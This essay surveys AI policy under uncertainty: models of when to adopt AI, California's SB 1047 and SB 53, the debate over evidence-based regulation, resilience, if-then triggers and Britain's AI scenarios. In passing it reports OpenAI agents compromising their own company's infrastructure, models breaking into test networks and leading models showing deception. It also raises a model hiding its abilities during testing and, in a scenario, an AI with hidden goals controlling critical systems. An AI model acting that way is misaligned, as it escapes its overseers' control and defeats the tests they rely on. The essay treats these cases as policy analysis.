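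It is therefore best to adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Adoption usually speeds up later, when people are fairly sure there will be no disaster. In the example, the old technology improves by 2% a year, and half of the sectors using the new one would be stuck with it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

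In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly in the more dangerous sectors, because faster progress also makes the permanent damage grow faster. Putting the example's numbers into the formula shows that only those sectors have to wait longer. The safest sector should switch sooner, after about 9 years with the faster technology compared with 18 with the slower one.

The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on the example's assumptions and are not a timetable. The discount rate is 4%, barely above the faster technology's growth rate, so permanent damage counts for 500 times its first-year amount with that technology, compared with about 71 times with the slower one. The example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is little reason to adopt it early.

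The general result depends on other assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman mostly consider cases where the damage would exceed everything the sector produces with the new technology. Where damage is smaller, faster progress speeds up adoption. They also assume that society learns about the danger equally quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely or might increase the risk. If regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best. The model also leaves out dangers that arise before anyone adopts a system, such as the theft of an unreleased model.

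Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A tax could correct this, but a single rate for every sector can't change which sectors adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most damage until the risk has fallen, while letting other sectors use it freely. These restrictions apply while the evidence is still coming in.

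### Learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disputes the case for delaying AI adoption. If regulators learn about harms mainly by watching people use AI, slower adoption also slows their learning. That generally favours adopting AI sooner, so that regulators discover problems while there is time to respond. The argument is stronger if people can later stop using AI.

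In another model, Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, so regulators don't have to predict which uses will be harmful. As with Howell's proposals for compensation and insurance, liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

These regulatory approaches differ more in where they get evidence than in how cautious they are. Learning from use makes sense for an AI system that schedules hospital staff, because nurses will notice a bad rota within days and the hospital can go back to its old method. It makes much less sense for a system that could help someone start a pandemic, because the first clear evidence might be the pandemic itself.

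### The veto of SB 1047

California had to choose between acting and waiting in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

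Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. In a letter quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), they complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" and said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties or create harmful weapons.

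Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and wrote that California's approach must be based on empirical evidence and science. He also objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security because a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. He added that the bill ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with the bill's sponsor that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so the veto is a poor precedent for waiting until one happens.

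### Can a demand for evidence block evidence?

Supporters of "evidence-based AI policy" want governments to meet a high standard of proof before they commit themselves. Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that a "highly committal policy" requires strong evidence of the risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. This position is reasonable for permanent, expensive laws. In the example above, such laws also did badly when a law passed later would still work.

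Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury. AI companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who would otherwise provide independent evidence. Some effects on society are also hard to measure in a laboratory.

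A lack of reported harm may be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. But in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without harm is evidence of safety. In practice, that depends on whether a danger would probably have appeared by now and whether people still use the same system. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a clean record may belong to a model that few people still use.

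Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, since they produce evidence. SB 1047 was mostly a process bill by this definition, although its prohibition on releasing dangerous models was substantive.

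They consider the downside of process rules practically negligible because, at worst, some companies might do unnecessary paperwork. That may be true of registering a few very large models, but the costs add up if a government adopts all 15 of the measures they list, and reports are useful only if somebody competent reads them. They also write that if reporting leads to heavier regulation, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, which is possible, but officials can also expand a rule for worse reasons.

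Their historical argument is less convincing. They show that tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded more evidence to delay regulation, and they invite readers to guess which of three quotations comes from the AI debate. The oldest is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco. By then researchers had already linked smoking to a great many deaths, whereas nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence about AI and mass casualties. A claim that evidence is lacking can be accurate in one debate even if it was a delaying tactic in another. The ozone layer is a better comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

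Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the article did not disclose. That is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. The two groups agree on more than the tone suggests. The seventeen asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies, and they too favoured a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues mainly object that the seventeen didn't specify what regulators should do about these measures.

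### California's second attempt and the "evidence dilemma"

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on AI, led in part by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had been among the seventeen. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, endorsed evidence-based policy but defined evidence broadly, to include technical tests, simulations and the history of other industries as well as harm that has already happened. The report recommended transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, much as Casper and colleagues had a few months earlier. California's later law, SB 53, took a similar approach.

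If regulators accept test results as evidence, they can act when tests first show that a model could cause harm, instead of waiting until it has hurt someone. But they then have to judge how well a test predicts what will happen outside the laboratory.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks and about which safeguards work takes longer to gather. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is Collingridge's dilemma with more emphasis on the standard of proof. It leaves open which mistake is worse, which in the licensing example depended on how much harm a late law could still prevent.

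### What became of the dangers named in 2023

Events since 2023 offer a rough test of both sides. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that year, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued for early rules. They gave four examples of dangerous capabilities that future models might have: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalized disinformation, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control. They wrote that models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this dangerous.

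The warning about cyberattacks has held up best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April a model broke into a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected network without human help in every run they completed, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

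The attack was easier than it would usually be, because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, it is no longer reasonable to call the capability speculative. Someone who insists on observed harm could still say that the evidence is missing, because a break-in on a simulated network harms nobody.

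The institute itself had underestimated the pace. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, in November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend too. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected its hardest test to remain unsolved for "a lot longer".

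These results exist because Britain set up the institute in 2023, before any model could do this. A government that had waited for a serious AI-run attack before hiring testers would have learned about the danger from the attack itself. This supports Casper and colleagues' claim that governments have to seek out evidence, but it doesn't show that a ban in 2023 would have been wise.

Some other feared harms have not appeared. Before 2023, researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find, and Anderljung and colleagues note that it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Yet there is no publicly known case of a mass killing with an AI-designed weapon. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated fakes, which many people expected to disrupt the 2024 elections, measurably changed the result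 of the US presidential election, although the data were limited. OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure in July 2026, but no AI system is known to have escaped human control permanently.

OpenAI raised an earlier false alarm in February 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A law against such models would have prevented little harm and held back useful research.

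A predicted harm may not have appeared because the warning was wrong, safeguards worked, or too little time has passed, and we can't tell which from the absence of harm alone. For biological weapons, the lack of observed harm since 2023 is only limited reassurance, because today's models are far more capable than those people used for most of that period.

### How far AI can move while a rule is being written

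Even after good evidence appears, officials need time to write a rule, consult the public and respond to objections. METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, if a rule took 18 months to write, the time horizon of new models would double five times before it took effect, for example from one hour to 32 hours.

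This calculation illustrates the pace and is not a forecast. The trend could slow, and the length of software task that a model can complete does not measure how much harm it could do. The estimate has also changed. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025, and noted that its trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with AI companies' internal data. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for real work and 41 times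 as long as Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Officials should therefore be wary of using test results to judge what AI can do in an ordinary workplace.

Regulators would have more time if the trend were slower, but those who prefer to wait would still have to allow time both to write the rule and to build the safeguard.

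## Which measures are worth taking if advanced AI never arrives?

Some safeguards would be worth having even if advanced AI never came, so a government could start on them without deciding how long to wait for evidence. Supporters call these "no-regret" measures. Strictly speaking, a measure is no-regret only if its benefits would outweigh its public cost and its harm to innovation even if the feared event had no chance of happening.

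People often use the label "no-regrets" more loosely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research, who broadly agreed on the need for "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps that improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions about AI. One option the federation drew from the discussion was a central hub for advanced AI risk, modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center. If AI stalled, the country would have paid for a hub with little to coordinate. The hub might still be a good hedge, but its supporters would have to argue that advanced AI is likely enough to justify the cost.

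### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their plan to build capacity now and avoid heavy rules "radical optionality". They rest it on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to respond.
3. A transformative technology with military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
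4. Building the necessary institutions takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

The first assumption is a modest bet on the future. Winter and Bullock accept that their policies would mostly be redundant if progress levelled off and transformative AI was clearly not coming. So by the strict test, the programme as a whole is a hedge, although some parts would be useful anyway.

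Protecting whistleblowers is worthwhile even if advanced AI never arrives, because models that already exist can be dangerous. Winter and Bullock want US law to protect employees who tell the government about a serious danger even when their company has broken no law, as it already does for railway workers who report hazardous conditions. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They write that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal but might have done significant harm.

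Reporting rules would require companies to send an agency details that they can't safely publish, such as how they protect their models from theft. The Biden administration proposed a rule of this kind, and Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but didn't object to the basic idea. However, someone also has to run the tests described in those emails, and someone in government has to understand the results.

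Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more experts than they currently need. They suggest a "reserve corps" of people from private companies whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They also want governments to test more models, and note that Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much money as its American counterpart.

Their remaining proposals include better security for model weights and definitions that officials can update. SB 1047, for example, would have set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another law to change the threshold, which would have been much slower than having an agency update it. But startups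 may find a fixed threshold reassuring, and voters can't remove agency officials as they can legislators.

### Is a 5% chance of success enough?

Winter and Bullock justify almost unlimited spending on such measures by arguing that even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" would repay the cost a thousand times over.

For the average benefit to be a thousand times the cost, the benefit in the successful case would have to be 20,000 times the cost. A $50 million testing programme would need to bring $1 trillion in benefits if it worked, and a $20 billion programme would need to bring $400 trillion, which is more than the world produces in three years. A programme could have "some positive impact" and still bring far less than that.

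Breaking even is much easier, because the benefit only has to be 20 times the cost. The $50 million testing programme would then need to produce $1 billion in benefits if it worked, which is plausible if its testers might catch a dangerous flaw before a model's release. The argument therefore supports substantial but not unlimited spending on testing.

The calculation also leaves out harmful side effects. Suppose a programme has a 5% chance of helping and a 4% chance of doing equally great harm, perhaps because thieves steal its files on how to misuse AI. To break even, its benefit must now be 100 times its cost. If the two chances are equal, the programme isn't worth its cost on average, however high the stakes are. Winter and Bullock tell governments to avoid counterproductive measures and to fund those likely to do more good than harm. But their second assumption makes this difficult,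 because officials who don't know what the risks are or how best to respond may not be able to tell which measures are which.

Capacity is also valuable only if a government uses it. In the earlier hypothetical, a $10 trillion disaster has a 10% chance of happening. If a well-prepared government would pass a law that prevented 5% of the loss, and an unprepared one would pass a law that prevented 3%, being prepared is worth $20 billion on average. That value falls to $10 billion if there is only an even chance that the government would pass any law in time, and to zero if the legislature is certain to do nothing.

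### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the same measures, although they hold the normal technology view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they urge governments to focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three groups of resilience policies as "no regret". One protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Another builds knowledge and skill, for example by funding research on AI risks and hiring technical experts for government. The third is more specific defences, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They say these policies will help whatever happens to AI, which is plausible but doesn't show that each one is worth its cost. For example, supporting newspapers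 might do some good in every future but still be a poor use of public money.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticise non-proliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments might require licences to build it, restrict exports of chips, or ban the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think this approach is brittle. The techniques for building AI are widely known and the cost keeps falling, so controls would have to become ever stricter to stay effective. If most people had to rely on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them could affect a huge number of products, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if someone stole an approved model or found a much cheaper way to build one, the controls would fail and society would have few other defences.

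They also doubt that developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. A criminal who wants to steal a company's passwords may ask a model for a persuasive email, and the model can't distinguish that request from a marketer's. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, in a reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They say that an intervention is more extraordinary the more of these three marks it has:

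- It restricts an activity because of expected harm, before anyone has shown that the harm is real.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Some resilience measures have them too. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, such as made-to-order DNA. If a government made screening compulsory because it feared AI-assisted attacks, it would be acting on an expected harm and placing the burden on suppliers, who are not the attackers. The measure still seems justified, because it costs little and would also stop an attacker who had never used AI.

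Their plans for cybersecurity would have experts use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which often can't afford to do it themselves. Governments would also pay people who find and report flaws, as technology companies already do. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that freely available programs have for years been able to find flaws on a scale no person could match, and that defenders made these programs a core part of their work. The early years of the internet were still rough, and teenagers brought down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a difficult transition this time too.

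They accept that restricting access to a new model might help, but think it would delay attackers by a few months at most. Those months could be valuable if defenders use them to fix flaws. Suppose a hospital takes 12 months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and attackers get a similar model 4 months after the hospital does. The hospital is exposed for 8 months. If better funding reduced the repair time to 3 months, the hospital would finish before the attackers got the model. With the funding but no restriction, it would be exposed for 3 months. In this example, resilience shortens the exposure more than restriction does, but the hospital is fully protected only with both.

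Governments have not invested much in resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this is because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government is not good at. By contrast, a president can act alone to restrict a handful of AI companies, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that create the risk. If they are right, resilience may work less well in practice than in theory.

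### Where resilience could fail

Resilience works best when the damage is limited and the people repairing it are still in charge. It is harder to rely on when an AI system has escaped its operators' control. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same defences would still help, since stronger banks and power grids are harder for anyone to attack. They also argue that companies give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so a badly flawed system would fail early.

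A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass those early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem that developers can address. They describe catastrophic loss of control as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show that the risk is zero. That possibility is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't justify relying on email filters in the meantime. When OpenAI's agents compromised the company's infrastructure, the problem arose inside the developer, so defences at hospitals and banks could not have prevented it.

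Some resilience measures might make this danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor put these in a separate group, which includes encouraging competition through open-weight models. Open models spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but they may make a superintelligent system harder to control if it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. A government that changes course can stop encouraging new releases but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

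### Rules that wait for a trigger

Neither programme specifies when a government should take stronger action. One reader of a short restatement of radical optionality by Bullock (2026) responded that deciding when to exercise the option is the harder problem. A government can make part of that decision in advance by using triggers, conditions that bring a stricter duty into force. Winter and Bullock recommend rules with triggers, also called if-then commitments, as an alternative to rigid rules.

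A trigger needs a threshold, a test and a prepared response. For instance, the threshold might be that an AI system can break into a typical hospital's network without human help. Testers could build a copy of such a network, with its normal defences running, and give the system ten attempts. If any attempt succeeded, the developer would have to let only approved security teams use the system for three months while hospitals repaired the flaws it had exploited.

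People who disagree about whether advanced AI will arrive can still support the same law if its requirements apply only once an AI system passes a threshold on specified tests. Someone who is certain that no system will ever pass the threshold should expect the law to cost no more than the tests. The law could also expire after five years if no system had come close to the threshold, so that it wouldn't remain in force indefinitely if progress stalled.

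Vague thresholds undermine such agreements. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting preferred thresholds based on important capabilities, such as automating research and development, to scores on academic tests. Capability thresholds make sense for planning, but a law would need to define them in more detail. OpenAI's agents already finish many short research tasks unaided but fail most of the complex coding ones, so a campaigner and a company lawyer could disagree about whether AI had automated research.

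The same problem arises with jobs. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) supports rules on the pace of job displacement only if disruption reaches what it calls Tier 2. A legislature would have to decide how many jobs must disappear, over what period, and who determines whether AI was the cause before it could write such a tier into law.

A precise threshold can also fail if the test is unreliable. GPT-6 Astra scored well below or well above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the software the testers used, so their choice of software would have decided whether a law triggered at 80% came into force. Developers might also have an incentive to choose the set-up that produces a lower score, so the law should specify who runs the test and how hard they must try to get the best performance.

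Even a good test produces false alarms. Suppose 5% of models have a dangerous ability, and a test detects 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. A flagged model would have only about a one-in-three chance of being dangerous, which is a weak basis for banning it.

Testers could then give the flagged models a second test. If that test is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated, about four in five of the models that fail both will be dangerous. But requiring two failures also raises the number of dangerous models that the trigger misses, from 5 to between 9 and 10. A sensible law would therefore start with mild measures, such as a short delay and a second test, and reserve heavier restrictions for models that fail both. The second test adds little if it shares a flaw with the first, or if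 a model hides its abilities during testing.

The trigger must also activate early enough for the response to work. Suppose an AI system becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and a response takes about seven months to put in place. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will double about twice in that time, so the trigger should be set at 10 hours. If the response could start within days, the trigger could be set much closer to 40 hours, with fewer false alarms. The federation suggests wargames and contingency plans for incidents such as a loss of control, which could help officials find out how long their response takes.

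### Comparing the measures

The table compares some of these measures by their net cost if AI stalls, their value if it doesn't, and how easily a government could undo them. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Net cost if AI stalls | Value if it does not | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing flaws in hospital and power-grid computers | Low or none, since ordinary criminals attack them too | High against cyberattacks | Easy |
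| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Low | High against some biological attacks | Fairly easy |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Very low | Depends on whether officials act | Requires a new law |
| Requiring companies to report test results | Low | Depends on who reads the reports | Requires a new law |
| Setting up a testing body | Moderate, mainly in scarce experts | High if ministers use the results | Easy to close, hard to rebuild |
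| Securing model weights | Moderate | High, unless thieves already have them | Easy |
| Requiring a licence to release a model | High | Uncertain | Hard once an industry has adapted |
| Encouraging open-weight models | Low | Could help defenders or attackers | Impossible for models already released |

Fixing security flaws in computers comes closest to a no-regret measure in the strict sense, because it protects people from criminals who already exist. A testing body is a hedge in case advanced AI arrives, and a licensing requirement is a much larger bet that it will. A cheap measure can still be irreversible, as with open-weight models, so low cost alone doesn't make a measure safe to try.

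Economists have made similar comparisons for policies that would help people who lose work to AI. Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven of them in *Economic Policy for AGI*. Both work at Google DeepMind, but the DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, says its essays do not represent Google's official view. They consider how durable each policy would be across different scenarios, whether governments could carry it out, and how it would affect people's welfare and their power as citizens. They assess durability separately from feasibility, which is useful because a policy might suit every future and still have no chance of passing.

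*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, used an automated multi-agent method to assess 24 policies across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to a theoretical economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy centred on a negative income tax, under which the government pays people with low incomes.

Suppose the government guarantees everyone $12,000 a year and reduces the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and someone who earns $24,000 receives nothing. If the second person loses their job, the payment rises to $12,000, and nobody has to decide whether AI caused the job loss. The policy therefore has something like a built-in trigger, without the disputes over definitions.

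But "least regret" is a weaker claim than "no regret". If AI stalled, the tax would still reduce poverty, but it would be expensive, and people would come to rely on it. Forecasts about AI can't settle the old political question of whether it would be worth the money. In a July 2026 working paper, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner examine how the US government's debt and policy options would change under several combinations of faster growth, greater inequality and lost jobs. They conclude that policies that work in different scenarios would be especially valuable.

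A cheaper step is to find out now which policies work. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $200 million to research, including large trials of promising public policies. The results could improve ordinary employment programmes even if AI changed little. AI companies have an interest in policies that leave them free to develop their products, so it would be better if independent researchers chose the trials and published the results.

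### Unused powers and scarce attention

Critics of radical optionality worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock admits that nobody can rule out abuse, but argues that a sudden public demand for regulation might come anyway, and that companies would then be better off with regulators who know what they are doing.

The objection is much stronger against some powers than others. Test results alone don't allow an official to close a company, but emergency powers might. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their programme for this reason. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract. Yet a government might want those same powers in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock rely on elected politicians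 to oversee the regulators, which offers less protection if the politicians themselves want to misuse the powers.

Politics can also weaken a regulator, and a testing body that takes five years to build could lose its best people in a few months. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the US Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. In this reader's view, that makes it very hard to build the expert staff that radical optionality needs.

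No-regret measures also compete for legislative time and expert staff. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock, who cite the figure to show how hard it would be to reverse a bad AI law. With so few laws passed, a bill on AI reporting may displace one on pandemics or bank fraud. More money can't quickly end the shortage of experts, whom the United States and the European Union already struggle to hire. If an agency assigns five of its ten qualified model testers to read company reports, it will test fewer models. Governments should therefore rank even cheap measures instead of adopting every one that would do some good.

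The opposite complaint is that such measures would be too weak if the worst happened. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026), a RAND report on 26 tabletop games about AGI, concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. Games reflect what their designers and players imagine, but the concern is reasonable, because even a well-informed government might be unable to stop a dangerous system. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough and that stricter regulation could then be necessary. They add that people who want stricter rules now should support their programme anyway, because a treaty banning the most advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future.

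That advice makes sense if the cheap measures would make a stronger response work better. For example, a ban on dangerous training runs would need inspectors who could recognize one. A government that had built a testing body would already employ some. An awareness campaign might cost less than the testing body but do nothing to make a ban enforceable. Before funding a measure as preparation for the worst case, officials should be able to name the stronger response it would support and estimate how long that response would take.

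## How do governments act on these scenarios today?

Some governments already rehearse their responses to advanced AI, and a few have passed laws on it. Most rehearsals use scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of possible futures. Officials use them to test their plans, not as forecasts. Because a scenario commits nobody to anything, its writers can include futures they think unlikely. Legislators have less freedom because they must specify which dangers a law covers and which companies must obey it.

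### Britain's five futures

One of the most detailed sets is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the office wrote with AISI and Britain's technology ministry. The office began with six "critical uncertainties", meaning things that will strongly shape the future of AI and that nobody can yet predict:

- how capable AI becomes
- who builds the best systems and who can use them
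- whether the systems stay under control, and how well criminals and hostile states exploit them
- how widely people adopt AI and how much freedom they give it
- whether it replaces workers or helps them
- how far countries cooperate

For each uncertainty, the office described two extremes for 2030 and put a five-point scale between them. For its first set, in 2023, it combined the extremes of five uncertainties, which gave 32 futures, far too many to be useful. It discarded those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the new set, the office kept this framework but rewrote the stories, giving one a new theme, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

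The five scenarios follow three trajectories. In the first, progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, which is close to AGI. In the third, progress accelerates and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
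|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Scenarios with equally capable AI can turn out very differently. AI is no more capable in Open Frontier than in Slow Burn, but in Open Frontier anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best, so cheap tools and cyberattacks both spread. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have equally capable AI. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most decisions and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, companies replace their staff, unemployment reaches recession levels and most of the profits leave Britain. An official who knew exactly when AGI would arrive would still not know which of these two scenarios to prepare for.

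The office doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is. Departments can therefore use the scenarios without first agreeing on probabilities, but they can't calculate from them whether a measure is worth its cost. They can only find out where the measure would fail. The office also leaves out any response by the British government, so that officials can add their own policy and see what changes. This means the unemployment in Transformation Economy isn't a forecast, since the scenario has the government do nothing for four years.

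The five scenarios leave out two possibilities that matter here. The first is that AI stalls at its 2026 level, since even the lowest capability score describes AI that is much better than today's and writes nearly all code. The second is that AI becomes very capable but is adopted slowly, which is roughly what people who see AI as a normal technology expect. The Government Office for Science acknowledges this second possibility, and a careful department could add it as a sixth scenario.

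### Testing a retraining scheme

In one hypothetical policy, the government pays for any office worker who has lost a job to AI to take a one-year course in installing and auditing AI systems.

In the Slow Burn scenario, few people would enrol in the scheme. AI replaces only the most junior and routine work, and some employers hire fewer people instead of cutting jobs. School-leavers who were never hired have not lost a job, so the scheme would turn away many of the people AI had hurt. Those who finished the course would find few openings, because there are only a limited number of new jobs installing and auditing AI.

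In the Open Frontier scenario, banks, technology companies and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most find other work, but often at much lower pay. A scheme to retrain these workers would be popular, and would train too many people for the same few well-paid jobs. Courses in nursing or teaching might serve them better, since AI has a limited effect on employment in health and education.

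Augmented Growth suits the scheme best, because there are many new jobs in running and overseeing AI. But most people whose work changes keep their jobs, so they couldn't enrol. Some of them lose skills they would need if their AI system failed, and a part-time course for people in work might do more good.

The scheme fails badly in Transformation Economy. From 2029, companies suddenly replace large numbers of office workers, and only half of them find new work. Most of the new jobs require manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so the scheme's courses would teach the wrong skills. Tax revenue falls and welfare costs rise just as applications rise sharply. Better courses would have a limited effect because training doesn't create vacancies. If 100,000 people are competing for 50,000 jobs, a course mainly changes which of them get hired.

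Take-Off is at least as hard on workers, but the economy grows quickly, so a government might be able to pay for income support if it could tax the AI's owners. The scheme to retrain accountants would not address the larger danger in this scenario, which is that the leading AI system has hidden goals and controls critical systems.

Judging by the exercise, a better scheme would admit people who had never been hired and people still in work, and officials would choose courses each year based on where the vacancies were. Those changes help in nearly every scenario. The scheme could also expand automatically when unemployment passed a set level, with income support ready in case the jobs ran out. If the scheme takes two years to set up and a course takes one, a government that decides at the start of 2027 will have no graduates until the start of 2030, a year after the layoffs begin in the two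 worst scenarios.

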